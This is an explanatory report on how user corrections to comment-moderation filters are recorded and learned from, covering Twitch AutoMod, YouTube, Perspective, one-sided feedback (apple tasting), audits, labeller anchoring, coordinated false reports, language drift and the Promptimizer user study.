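*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small model that answers a yes-or-no question written by the operator, such as whether a text promotes violence. It had an F1 of 91.3% in its developers' test of how well it adapts to new categories. But it flagged too much when Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy. It flagged 34% of random posts, and only 7% of those were harmful. The developers had balanced their test between matching and non-matching texts, so the F1 doesn't show how far false alarms can outnumber correct flags when harmful posts are rare. The model may also handle one specific question better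 than a long policy.

Shieldstral returns a score, so a user could make it less strict by raising the threshold. If a prompted model returns only "remove" or "keep", the user has to find wording that has the same effect. A better filter would let users describe what to remove and use a slider to set how readily to remove it.

A filter can also combine a description with past decisions, much as participants did when they pasted examples into their prompts. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models that read written rules but return a choice or a probability instead of generating text. They added the five most similar past decisions to the rules. Jev generally became better at picking the rule that a comment broke. The examples often changed how many comments Laya flagged without making it better at telling good comments from bad.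 Majumdar and colleagues found that using the most similar posts as examples made models flag too much, and that typical examples of each label worked better.

Better models also can't supply preferences that the user forgot to mention. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe a social media feed they would like. Half then answered questions from an AI interviewer, and the other half wrote a new description using written advice. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview and 29% preferred the one from their first description. Written advice made no significant difference.

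Vague descriptions cause similar problems in choosing interesting posts and in removing abuse, although the tasks differ. Before the filter runs, an interviewer could ask the creator who wants to keep heated argument whether calling the governor a clown counts as a personal attack.

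## How a correction is recorded and changes later decisions

Even a carefully set up filter will sometimes hide a comment its user wanted to see. The user can usually press a button to report the mistake, but the effect of that button varies a lot between services. In this section, the user is first a reader, then a channel's moderators or creator, and finally a website that sent corrections to Perspective.

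### Five outcomes of one correction

Suppose a reader's threshold is 0.70. The filter hides the comment about the city budget, "This is the dumbest plan the council has ever had, and you fell for it," because it scored 0.74. The reader opens it and tells the service, "This should not have been hidden." The service can respond in five ways:

| Outcome | What changes | When | What else it affects | How to undo it |
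|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Whether this comment is visible | At once | Nothing | Hide the comment again |
| Exception | A list of permitted words or senders | At once | Every comment with that word or from that sender | Delete the entry |
| Threshold shift | One number | At once | All comments that score between the old and new thresholds | Move the threshold back |
| Personal model update | The reader's stored examples or weights | At once for examples in a prompt, otherwise after training | Comments that the model treats as similar | Delete the example, or retrain without it |
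| Training example for the shared model | The data behind everyone's scores | At the next retraining, if the service uses the example | Possibly any comment, for any user | Retrain the shared model without it |

An override can't cause mistakes elsewhere, but the reader will have to correct the next similar comment too. An exception saves them that work but can easily cover too much. If the service permits the word "dumbest", it also shows "Only the dumbest people live in this town." If it permits the sender, it shows everything that person writes later, including real abuse.

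The service cannot tell from the click which outcome the reader wants. The reader may like this commenter, not mind the word, find the filter too strict in general, or enjoy mockery of politicians. The service could ask, or it could override this decision at once and wait for more corrections before making broader changes.

Waiting helps only if the service records more than the click. When a moderator approves a held chat message, Twitch reports the text, the sender, the moderator, the category and level that AutoMod assigned, and the decision, according to its developer guide, *EventSub Subscription Types*. Twitch can also report which passages AutoMod flagged when it first holds a message. A service that adjusts thresholds should also store the score and the threshold at the time, since both can change.

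### Twitch's escalating lists

By 2016, Twitch's AutoMod filter automatically told senders when their messages were waiting for a moderator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s Twitch chat gets nicer with AI-powered moderation* (2016). In May 2017, Twitch updated AutoMod so that moderators' decisions would also add terms to their channel's lists of permitted and blocked terms, as Petrocelli announced in *AutoMod 2.0* (2017). AutoMod would let messages with a permitted term through unless it found something else wrong with them. It would block messages with a blocked term without asking the moderators.

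These automatic entries were temporary at first. Petrocelli's example was the name of the astronomer Carl Sagan, which AutoMod had mistaken for a very bad word during its early training. Each time moderators approved a held message with the name, AutoMod permitted it for longer:

| Approval | "Carl Sagan" is permitted for |
|---|---|
| First | One hour |
| Second | One day |
| Third | Seven days |
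| Fourth | Good |

When a period ran out, AutoMod held the next message that contained the name, and the moderators decided again. If they denied it at any stage, the sequence started over. A term therefore needed four approvals in a row and at least eight days and an hour to become permanent. Moderators who were already sure could add a term permanently by hand.

Twitch wanted to be certain that moderators meant to put a term on the permanent list, and requiring four approvals in a row protects a channel against careless clicks. Suppose moderators wrongly approve an abusive term one time in ten. If a single approval were permanent, the term would have a 10% chance of getting onto the list at its first review. The chance of four wrong approvals in a row is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, if the mistakes are independent.

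The delay also gives other moderators a chance to disagree and leaves time for circumstances to change. A streamer's name may be harmless in chat on Monday and used in a harassment campaign by Thursday. But the steps do little against a mistake that moderators make consistently. If nobody on the team knows that a phrase is a slur, they will approve it all four times.

Expiry is especially useful for blocked terms. AutoMod rejects messages with a blocked term before moderators review them, so the team might never notice that it had blocked a harmless word. When a temporary block expires, the word comes back for review.

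Temporary permissions create extra work for moderators when a term is rare. If a phrase comes up once a month, each permission runs out before anyone uses the phrase again, so moderators have to approve it four times over three months before the list saves them any effort.

At least part of this mechanism still exists. Twitch's *EventSub Reference* includes a field that marks terms added because a moderator approved or denied a held message. Blocked terms can still have an expiry date, though the durations may have changed since 2017. Moderators can easily undo a mistaken block by removing the term from the channel's list.

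But moderators can only correct decisions that reach them. Petrocelli announced that AutoMod would hold messages containing globally banned words so each channel could decide case by case. When Shukla and colleagues tested AutoMod more than seven years later, some messages, mostly ones containing slurs, never reached the moderators' queue.

### Moving the threshold after each mistake

A correction can also move a reader's threshold by a fixed step:

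after a false positive: new threshold = old threshold + u

after a false negative: new threshold = old threshold − d

The step up, u, makes the filter more lenient, and the step down, d, makes it stricter. A reader who minds seeing abuse four times as much as losing a good comment could use u = 0.01 and d = 0.04. A reader with the opposite priorities could use u = 0.04 and d = 0.01. Both start at 0.70 and make the same six corrections, beginning with the budget comment:

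| Correction | Score | Mistake | Threshold if seeing abuse is 4 times worse | Threshold if losing a comment is 4 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.74 | Wrongly hidden | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.79 | Wrongly hidden | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.66 | Wrongly shown | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.82 | Wrongly hidden | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.62 | Wrongly shown | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.86 | Wrongly hidden | 0.66 | 0.84 |

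Both readers complained four times about hidden comments and twice about abuse. The first reader's threshold changed by 4 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.04 = −0.04, so the filter is stricter than at the start. The second reader's threshold rose by 4 × 0.04 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.14. The first reader's filter would still hide the budget comment, so a service that uses this rule also needs an override. Without one, the reader would press the button and see no change.

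To see why the steps should have the same ratio as the costs, consider only comments that score very close to the threshold. Let p be the share of them that the reader wants hidden. The filter hides a comment just above the threshold, which is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and shows a comment just below it, which is a mistake with probability p. If equal numbers of comments fall on either side and the reader reports every mistake, the steps up and down cancel out when:

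u × (1 − p) = d × p

which rearranges to:

p = u / (u + d)

This gives 0.2 for the first reader and 0.8 for the second. The best threshold for a calibrated score was c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), so the two formulas agree if u is proportional to the cost of a false positive and d to the cost of a false negative. The rule's big advantage over the formula is that the score doesn't need to be calibrated. For the first reader, the threshold drifts towards the point where they want one in five borderline comments hidden, whether the classifier scores those comments 0.2 or 0.6.

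The argument fails if the service also counts mistakes far from the threshold. Take a reader who minds both kinds of mistake equally and has a threshold of 0.8. Out of 1,000 comments, the filter wrongly hides 5 and wrongly shows 40. With equal steps, the 40 steps down outweigh the 5 steps up, so the threshold falls. Suppose that at 0.7 the filter makes 25 mistakes of each kind. The steps then cancel out and the threshold stays there, but the filter makes 50 mistakes instead of 45. The service can avoid this by moving the threshold only after corrections to borderline comments.

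The calculation also assumes that readers report both kinds of mistake equally often, which is unlikely if they can't see what the filter hides.

Doubling both steps doesn't change the relative weight of the two kinds of error. The threshold adapts faster but also fluctuates more once it is roughly right. A service could start with large steps and shrink them as corrections accumulate.

### How one label spreads through a personal model

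A personal model can be more selective than a threshold, but a label doesn't explain why the reader wanted the comment.

Suppose the budget comment has two features that the model recognises, mockery of officials and direct address, each with a value of 1. A common training step changes the weight of each feature by:

learning rate × (label − score) × feature

The label for "show" is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, each of the two weights changes by 0.5 × (0 − 0.74) × 1 = −0.37. If the constant stays the same, the budget comment's score falls from 0.74 to 0.58. The next comment with the same features and original score also gets 0.58, so the filter shows it, as the reader hoped.

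But a personal insult may also address the reader directly. If it scored 0.76 before the correction, the lower weight for direct address reduces its score to 0.69, just under the reader's threshold of 0.70. The reader only defended a joke about the council, but the correction also lets this insult through. Labelling a few insults "hide" would fix this by raising the weight for direct address again.

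Taking a label back is harder if it has changed the model's weights than if it is only an example in a prompt. The service can't just reverse the change, because every later training step started from the changed weights. It has to return to a copy of the model saved before it used the label, then repeat the later training without that label. This takes little compute for one person's output layer and much more for a large shared model.

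### What Twitch and YouTube learn from reviews

Twitch has since added an AutoMod option called Smart Detection, which learns moderation rules from moderators' actions. Shukla and colleagues described it as a beta feature in 2025 and left it out of their audit because it depends on manual moderation. It may still be in beta, and there seem to be no public measurements of how well it works.

The description also leaves unclear which actions count, how many Smart Detection needs, and whether one channel's decisions affect others. A learned rule could cover insults that share no words with earlier ones, which a list of terms can't do. But a mistaken learned rule may be hard to find and even harder to remove, while a moderator can read a list and delete the wrong entry.

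Twitch also said that Suspicious User Detection, a separate tool that looks for banned people who return under new accounts, would learn from the actions streamers take, according to an announcement quoted in PC Gamer's *Twitch's new 'machine learning' ban evasion detector will be switched on*. Those corrections are about senders, so they don't teach AutoMod which messages are abusive.

YouTube's comment filter has used creators' decisions since at least its 2016 test version. Creators in the test could have YouTube hold potentially inappropriate comments for them to approve, hide or report. In *New tools to shape conversations in your comments section*, YouTube warned that the filter would hold some acceptable comments and miss some unwanted ones, but promised that it would take creators' reviews into account and get better at choosing which comments to hold.

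YouTube did not explain whether a creator's reviews change only the filter on their own channel or also a shared model. In a shared model, approvals from comedy channels could let more crude jokes through on a channel for children. Learning only from each channel's own reviews would prevent that, but a creator who reviews ten comments a month would wait a long time for any improvement. Shrinkage could combine the two approaches, as it does for personal models.

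YouTube also did not specify whether its system learns different things from hidden comments and reported ones. The system probably should, because a report suggests that a comment breaks YouTube's rules, which has an obvious bearing on other channels, while a creator may hide a comment for a reason that does not, such as that it spoils the end of a film.

### Corrections sent to Perspective

Google's launch announcement for Perspective, *When computers learn to swear*, said that corrections from users could help its shared model score future comments better. Websites submitted these corrections through a method called SuggestCommentScore. A reader's correction could reach Perspective this way only if the website or tool they were using passed it on.

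In its November 2019 technical definition of the service, Google describes the suggested scores as training data. To correct the budget comment, a site would send the text with a better toxicity score, such as 0 if it was not toxic at all. The site could also score separate passages, for example giving "you fell for it" a higher score than the rest.

A suggestion could include the article and the comment that the text replied to, so a moderator could supply the context that made a remark harmless. This may not have helped much because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, Perspective scored each text in isolation. A model given only the words must give the same score to a joke and an insult that are worded identically, however many corrections it receives.

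Sites could also add a community identifier, which, according to Google's definition, allowed models to be trained for particular communities. Such a model would be a compromise between a personal model and a shared one. Members of a boxing forum could teach it that "I'll knock you out on Saturday" is banter, without making the shared model more tolerant of the same sentence under a news article.

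When a site suggested a score, Perspective's reply contained information about languages and a token that the site itself had supplied, but no new score or reference number. The 2019 definition includes methods for scoring comments and suggesting scores but none for withdrawing a suggestion, so a moderator who pressed the wrong button had no equally simple way to take the correction back.

The public record shows what sites could send to Jigsaw, but not what Jigsaw did with it. There seem to be no published figures on how many suggestions arrived or how many Jigsaw used. It is also unclear how Jigsaw checked them, how much weight it gave them relative to crowd workers' ratings, and whether they led to any community models. Google's announcement mentions models the company trained with the *New York Times*, but does not link them to this method.

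Jigsaw did not fully document Perspective's updates or data sources, according to Hartmann and colleagues. A site that saw a better score a month after submitting a correction therefore could not tell whether the correction was the reason. A single correction was unlikely to matter much, because Perspective's training data contained 38 million records.

Whatever Perspective learned from these suggestions will become unavailable when the service closes. Sites that kept copies of their corrections can still use them as labelled examples for another classifier.

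## How learning from its own decisions can mislead a filter

A filter that learns from corrections also determines which comments its user can correct. A reader who never sees hidden comments can report only the abuse it missed, so every correction makes the filter stricter. "User" here means a reader filtering their own view, except where reports feed a shared model.

### How one-sided feedback tightens a filter

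Suppose a reader gets 1,000 comments a week, wants 100 of them hidden, and minds both kinds of mistake equally.

| Score | Comments | Reader wants hidden | Reader wants to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 150 | 20 | 130 |
| Below 0.5 | 650 | 6 | 644 |

The threshold starts at 0.8, and the reader reports every unwanted comment they see. The service lowers the threshold by 0.005 for each reported comment that scored within 0.1 of it. The reader makes 20 such reports in the first week, so the threshold falls to 0.7. It falls by another 0.1 in each of the next two weeks.

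| Week | Threshold | Hidden | Wrongly hidden | Wrongly shown | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 16 | 66 | 82 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 100 | 46 | 46 | 92 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 200 | 126 | 26 | 152 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 350 | 256 | 6 | 262 |

By the fourth week, the filter makes three times as many mistakes as in the first, and its precision has dropped from 68% to 27%. But the service can count only the complaints, which have fallen from 66 to 6, so the filter appears to have improved a lot.

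If the reader could also see what the filter hid, the threshold would stop falling in the second week. They could then report 30 wrongly hidden comments just above the threshold and 20 wrongly shown ones just below it. If each report moved the threshold by the same amount in either direction, it would rise by 0.05. Real readers report far fewer mistakes than this one, which slows the threshold's fall but doesn't reverse it.

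The service could also treat comments that a reader doesn't report as acceptable to that reader. In the first week, the reader saw 50 comments that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 and left 30 of them unreported, which is a good reason not to hide that group. This method works only if readers read the comments and report the bad ones. It also provides no information about comments that the filter already hides.

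### Warning screens and review queues

With a warning screen, the reader can also report false positives, but the comments they open are not a fair sample of those covered. People may open a comment because a friend wrote it, and friends' comments are probably more welcome than the rest. The service would then overestimate how many covered comments the reader wanted.

A review queue like YouTube's or Twitch's can instead bias the filter towards leniency. If moderators work through the queue but rarely read the published comments, nearly all their corrections concern comments the filter held by mistake.

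Large platforms face a similar choice. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*, a 2024 paper on learning under uncertainty, describes a moderation system that either removes a post automatically or sends it to a human reviewer. Automatic removal saves reviewers work, but the system only gets a label to learn from when someone reviews the post.

### The apple-tasting problem

Computer scientists call this kind of learning "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to a toy problem about a packaging plant, where a learner has to recognise rotten apples by sight. The learner finds out whether an apple was good if it tastes the apple, but not if it throws the apple away. For a filter, showing a comment is like tasting an apple, and hiding a comment is like throwing one away.

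Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Apple Tasting* how many mistakes the best possible learner must expect in the worst case under one-sided feedback, assuming that the right answers follow one fixed rule from a known family. Depending on the family, the expected number of mistakes stays below a constant, grows like the square root of the number of items, or grows in proportion to the number of items. The square-root case does not occur if the learner always finds out the right answer. One-sided feedback can therefore turn a limited number of mistakes into one that keeps growing, although the error rate still falls.

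An older bound by Helmbold and colleagues, which Raman and colleagues restate, gives a sense of scale. Take a learner that, with full feedback, would wrongly show at most S comments and wrongly hide at most H. With one-sided feedback, a randomised version of it can keep the expected number of mistakes over T comments to at most:

S + 2 × √(T × H)

With S = 10 and H = 4, a learner with full feedback makes at most 14 mistakes, however long it runs. With one-sided feedback, the bound is 410 mistakes over 10,000 comments and 4,010 over a million. The maximum error rate therefore falls from 4.1% to 0.4%, but the bound on total mistakes keeps growing with the number of comments.

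A filter that starts out lenient is easier to correct than one that starts out strict, because readers can only react to comments they see. If a reader wants to see everything except one running joke, the filter can show every comment until the joke appears and the reader reports it, so it makes only one mistake. If a reader wants to see only one running joke among thousands, the filter must either show many unwanted comments to find that joke or keep hiding it without learning that the reader wants it.

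Real readers sometimes contradict themselves, so no fixed rule matches their answers perfectly. Raman and colleagues also covered such noisy answers. If the family of rules is simple enough, the learner's extra mistakes over the best rule in the family still grow only slightly faster than the square root of the number of decisions.

Chase and Mehalel (2024) proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that whenever a randomised learner can succeed under a fixed rule, one without randomness can too. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose the order in which it judges a batch of items. This adds a fourth possibility, in which mistakes keep growing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. For a million items, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14. A service with a backlog of comments could use this by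 choosing which ones to test first.

### How a filter gets stuck

These results concern learners that sometimes show a comment just to test whether the user wants it. An ordinary filter shows only what it predicts the user will want. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) proved in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* that a learner of this second kind can stay wrong forever, even if it starts with a fair sample of labelled examples.

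Suppose a reader wants to see 60% of the comments in a certain dialect, and the filter hides all comments in a dialect if the reader seems to want less than half of them. The filter starts with five labelled comments in this dialect. There is a 32% chance that the reader wanted two or fewer of them. If so, the filter hides the whole dialect and gets no more labels that could show its estimate was too low. If the filter instead shows a dialect that the reader mostly doesn't want, it keeps getting labels, which correct the error.

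Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to show comments when the model is unsure:

show the comment if estimate + uncertainty margin > cutoff

The margin shrinks as the reader labels more similar comments. If the reader wants two out of five, the estimate is 40%, and a margin of one standard error adds 22 points. The total is 62%, above the 50% cutoff, so the filter keeps showing the group. If the reader still wants only 40% after 100 labels, the margin is 5 points and the total is 45%, so the filter hides the group. This mainly affects new users, who see more abuse while most kinds of comment still have few labels.

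Not every filter is misled in this way. Sculley's *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) considered people who never check their spam folders. It found that one-sided feedback can severely impair simple learners, but that the apple-tasting method may use more labels than a filter needs. According to Jiang and colleagues, apple tasting did worse in Sculley's spam tests than learning only from the messages that got through. However, people mostly agree on what spam is, so a personal toxicity filter would probably suffer more if its user never checked what it blocked.

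### Releasing a random sample

The most direct check is to show the user a few hidden comments at random. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains how the payment company Stripe did the equivalent for fraud. Stripe could never learn whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, and a fraud model it retrained after a year of blocking performed much worse than its predecessor. Manapat attributes this mainly to the missing outcomes. Stripe's remedy was to let through a small share of the payments the model would have blocked and give each of them extra weight.

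The weight is 1 divided by the probability of release. If a filter releases 10% of hidden comments, each released comment counts as ten. In the second week of the example, the filter wrongly hides 30 comments that score between 0.7 and 0.8. It releases three of them on average, and the reader's three complaints count as 30, the same as if the reader had seen all 30 comments.

The number will vary around that average. Some weeks the sample will include one of these comments and other weeks five, so the threshold will fluctuate. Stripe handles enough payments to smooth this out, but one reader's filter handles too few comments for that. Estimating the filter's precision to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 released comments. A filter that hides 50 comments a week and releases 5% of them would need 40 weeks to release that many.

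The bigger drawback is that a random sample exposes people to the abuse they wanted to avoid. In the fourth week of the example, a 10% release would show the reader about 26 wanted comments and 9 unwanted ones. Only 6 unwanted comments got past the filter that week, so the check would more than double the abuse the reader sees. Someone who turned on the filter because of a harassment campaign may reasonably refuse the check.

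Stripe reduced its costs by releasing fewer payments at higher scores, where the model was more certain. A comment filter could release 20% of comments just above the threshold and 1% of those near the top, then weight their labels by 5 and 100 to compensate. Readers would see less of the most obvious abuse, but not necessarily less of the most hurtful, because toxicity scores don't measure severity. A weight of 100 also makes one careless click count as much as 100 ordinary labels, so the service should cap the weights.

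The same weighting can partly correct for warning screens. If readers open one in five covered comments near the threshold and one in fifty near the top of the score range, their corrections get weights of 5 and 50. But the service has to estimate how often readers open comments, whereas it sets the probabilities for a random release itself. If readers mostly open comments from friends, weighting by score alone will not remove the bias.

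A periodic audit gives the reader more control. Every few months, the service asks them to judge 20 randomly chosen hidden comments at a time that suits them. In the example, an audit in the first week would find about 6 comments they wanted to see, and an audit in the fourth week would find about 15. An audit this small can't measure precision exactly, but it would reveal a serious problem. The drawback is the delay, since the filter in the example went wrong within three weeks.

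Another person could judge the sample and spare the reader the abuse, but the labels would then reflect that person's taste. Using another judge suits a channel better than a private feed, because a moderator can audit held comments without releasing any to the audience.

### When predictions change the user's answers

Even a fair sample can produce misleading labels if the user knows what the filter predicted. *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect for a model that learned one person's judgements. Participants judged the accuracy of tweets about COVID-19, not their toxicity.

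Each participant went through three sets of 26 tweets. Their answers to the first set trained two identical models. On the second set, one model predicted the participant's answers without showing them the predictions. On the third, the other model displayed its prediction next to each tweet. Both models kept learning as the participant answered. The team compared results for 50 people after excluding 11 whose models had stopped updating because of a software bug.

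Participants agreed with the model's predictions 74.7% of the time when they could see them and 65.6% of the time when they could not. The difference is two or three tweets in a set of 26, and it grew over the session. It appeared even though participants knew that the model was meant to copy them and could be wrong. Seeing the predictions did not make them more confident in their answers.

The visible predictions always came last, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference. Because tweets were randomly assigned to the two sets, the visible model is unlikely to have had easier tweets.

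The effect disappeared on tweets for which participants wrote down their reasons. That finding is exploratory, because participants had to explain only three answers per set and could choose which ones. They tended to explain answers they were confident about, and confident people may be harder to sway. But they also changed their answers more often on tweets they explained, which suggests that writing down reasons made them reconsider.

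Requiring people to give reasons would be hard in a real filter. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that people may step in only when a prediction is glaringly wrong, and by then they already disagree with it. The researchers suggest testing occasional requests for a reason instead.

Showing labellers a model's predictions can also make the model look better than it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled themes in conversations, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions, but the same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The number of quotes labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

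Neither experiment shows how strongly a toxicity score would sway someone. People may know better what offends them than whether a medical claim is true. But a notice that a comment "may be toxic" is also a prediction, and the reader sees it before the comment. A service can avoid this influence in audits by mixing comments the filter hid with comments it showed, and asking the reader to judge each one before revealing what the filter did.

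### Careless and organised reports

Mistaken reports do more harm as a filter gets stricter. Suppose the reader in the example also reports 1% of harmless comments by mistake. In the first week, that adds 9 mistaken reports to 66 genuine ones. By the fourth week, there are 6 of each, so half of the reports are wrong, and every report pushes the filter to hide more comments.

In a shared model, one user's mistaken feedback also affects other people. The closest evidence comes from research on email spam. *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (Sculley and Cormack, 2008) found that mistaken feedback could harm or even break the best spam filters of the time. The paper's fixes worked when the errors were random, but real people's errors remained difficult. A plausible reason is that random errors partly cancel out, while errors from shared misconceptions add up. If thousands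 of readers report opinions they dislike as abuse, more reports make the filter more likely to treat those opinions as abuse.

Faulty labels also make it hard to tell how good a filter is. Cormack and Kołcz report that, for spam, labels from user feedback contain more errors than the best filters make. If a filter is wrong on 1% of messages and users independently mislabel 3%, the filter and the users will disagree on about 4%, and the filter's error rate will look four times as high as it is.

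Organised false reporting is more dangerous because its errors all affect the same target. If a group reports everything from a particular community, a shared model may learn to treat that community's names, dialect or topics as signs of abuse. It could then hide comments by people the group never reported. There seem to be no public measurements of how often this happens to toxicity classifiers.

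One defence is to weight reporters by their past reliability. Let r be the share of a person's earlier judgements that later checks confirmed. A standard formula for combining independent yes-or-no votes gives that person a weight of:

weight = ln(r / (1 − r))

| Share confirmed | Weight |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |

One person who has been right 90% of the time outweighs five people who have been right 60% of the time. A new account starts at 50%, so even twenty new accounts together have no weight. Without shrinkage, someone who has been right three times out of three would get infinite weight. Adding five imaginary confirmed judgements and five imaginary rejected ones makes their record 8 out of 13, for a weight of 0.47.

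The formula assumes that people judge independently, but members of an organised group do not. A service should therefore count a sudden burst of similar reports as little more than one report, and limit how much any person or group can change the model. It can also wait to use reports until someone has checked a sample of them, and test each new version of the model on labels that reports can't alter.

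Much depends on who checks the reports. If a report counts as confirmed when most other users agree with it, people with minority views will look unreliable, and their reports will count for less, although a shared model already serves these readers worst. Checks by moderators who know the community are fairer but cost more. The safest default is to apply a correction only to the reader who made it, so that a false report can do little harm to others.

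### When language or the reader changes

Labels also go out of date. "Gammon", a word for ham, became a political insult in Britain, so an old label on the word may now mislead a filter. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) notes that ageing word lists miss new abuse and flag harmless text. *HALTT* (2026), which introduces a historical dictionary of hateful words, cites studies in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on text written long before or after their training data.

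*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most were worse at detecting hateful posts from later years. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts, for instance, fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

Much of that decline probably comes from a fall in the share of hateful posts rather than from changes in language. One small model appears to have labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. F1 drops as hateful posts become rarer, so even if GPT-4o had caught the same share of hateful posts and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless ones as in 2017, its F1 would have fallen to about 0.63.

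A second test better isolates the effect of new words. The team replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage that meant the same. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the sentences. Perspective changed its verdict on 2.9%, and GPT-4o on 9.4%.

One-sided feedback lets a filter adapt when a word becomes more offensive, but not when it becomes less so. If a harmless word becomes an insult, the filter shows it, the reader reports it, and the filter can learn. But if a community reclaims a slur, the filter keeps hiding the word and nobody complains. Outdated blocks pile up unless they expire, as Twitch's temporary ones do, or an audit finds them.

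Readers' preferences also change. Someone may want a very strict filter during a pile-on and regret it a month later. A personal model can adapt by giving older labels less weight. For example, if a label's weight halves every six months, it falls to one eighth of its original weight after 18 months.

Discounting old labels limits how much a reader's own judgements can count. If a reader adds 10 labels a month and each label's weight halves every six months, the total weight never exceeds that of about 92 fresh labels. If the weight halves every month, the limit is 20. At these limits, the shrinkage formula with k = 20 would base 82% of the estimate on the reader's own judgements in the first case and 50% in the second. Faster discounting helps a filter keep up with its user's changes of mind, but it also keeps the filter closer to the average user's taste.

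## Whether corrections improve the classifier: measured results

In the most direct test so far, three rounds of user corrections reduced a filter's mistakes from 29 to about 24 per 100 comments, but software that got no further help from the user did almost as well. For shared models, no platform seems to have published a controlled test of whether user corrections improve its toxicity classifier. "User" here means someone with their own filter, or a volunteer editor or viewer who sends feedback to a shared system.

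### Three questions and how to test them

To test whether corrections help the same user on new comments, researchers have the user label a random set of comments that the filter never learns from, and score the filter on them before and after the corrections. They also need a second copy of the filter, retrained by the same amount without the corrections. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the corrections or the extra training caused a gain. One user's result is weak evidence, because an accuracy of 70% on 100 comments has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points.

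To test whether corrections help other users, the service would train one copy of the shared model with the corrections and one without, then compare them on comments labelled by people who had sent no corrections. If the corrections raise recall from 60% to 65%, a test set with about 1,500 unwanted comments would give at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

To find out whether a gain lasts, researchers would repeat either test months later with new comments and new labels. They would have to keep the uncorrected copy for comparison, since both copies might score lower because the comments had become harder to classify.

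### How Promptimizer uses a correction

Wang and colleagues' tool, Promptimizer, lets users edit a filter's prompt in parts and correct either one mistake or a group of similar ones.

Suppose a creator's filter for personal attacks removes "The governor is a clown," but the creator wants to keep such comments. They select the comment, and a language model suggests a few reasons why the decision was wrong, such as that the comment mocks a public official and not another commenter. The creator then picks or edits a reason, which a click alone would not provide.

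The software then drafts several new versions of the prompt, each of which adds or changes a criterion for catching comments or leaving them alone. It tests every version on the comments the creator has already labelled, and shows how many mistakes each would fix and how many it would introduce. The creator chooses a version.

To correct a group of mistakes, the user starts from a list of common failure patterns. The language model explains each mistake, and the software groups similar explanations to form these patterns. Once the user picks one, the software drafts new prompts without asking for a reason. Some participants found the patterns too broad and preferred to fix one mistake they cared about. Others doubted that fixing a single comment would help with the next thousand.

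A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, which could be mistaken for an effect of the correction. Promptimizer therefore classifies each comment five times, alongside other comments in a different random order each time, and takes the majority answer. If the five answers differ, the software treats the comment as uncertain and gives it priority when selecting comments for the user to label.

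### The experiment with 16 people

Wang and colleagues tested Promptimizer with 16 social media users, mostly graduate students. Eight of them built a filter for political hate speech, using comments from *The Young Turks*. The other eight built one that found comments with detailed cultural knowledge about food. The published scores combine the two groups, so only half of the evidence concerns abuse.

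Each participant labelled 200 comments. The software built the first filter from 20 of them, participants looked for the filter's mistakes on another 80, and the last 100 were the test set. Participants then revised their filter three times. For comparison, an automatic prompt optimiser called ProTeGi revised the same starting filter for three rounds, using only labels participants had already given.

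| Filter | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 0.710 | 0.711 | 0.507 | 0.570 |
| After three rounds steered by the user | 0.756 | 0.717 | 0.599 | 0.638 |
| After three automatic rounds | 0.749 | 0.732 | 0.598 | 0.630 |

The "F1" and "Accuracy" labels in the paper must have been swapped. The figure printed under "F1" before revision is 0.710, but an average F1 can't be higher than the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, which is 0.59.

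On this interpretation, the user's three rounds raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points and F1 by 0.068. The gains in accuracy, F1 and recall were all statistically significant. Precision hardly changed, as in the team's comparison of labels, rules and prompts.

The automatic rounds achieved nearly the same accuracy, with the two revised filters differing by 0.7 points, or less than one comment in 100. The experiment therefore supports the claim that revising a prompt against a person's labels improves it. It doesn't show that the person's choices during the revision improved it further, although a study of 16 people could easily have missed a modest benefit.

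Part of the gain in F1 may also reflect Promptimizer's cautious starting filter. The filter that ProTeGi built from scratch with the 20 starting labels had a higher F1, 0.604, because it caught more of what participants wanted to catch. Half of the improvement from steering only brought Promptimizer's filter up to that score. The two starting filters were about equally accurate.

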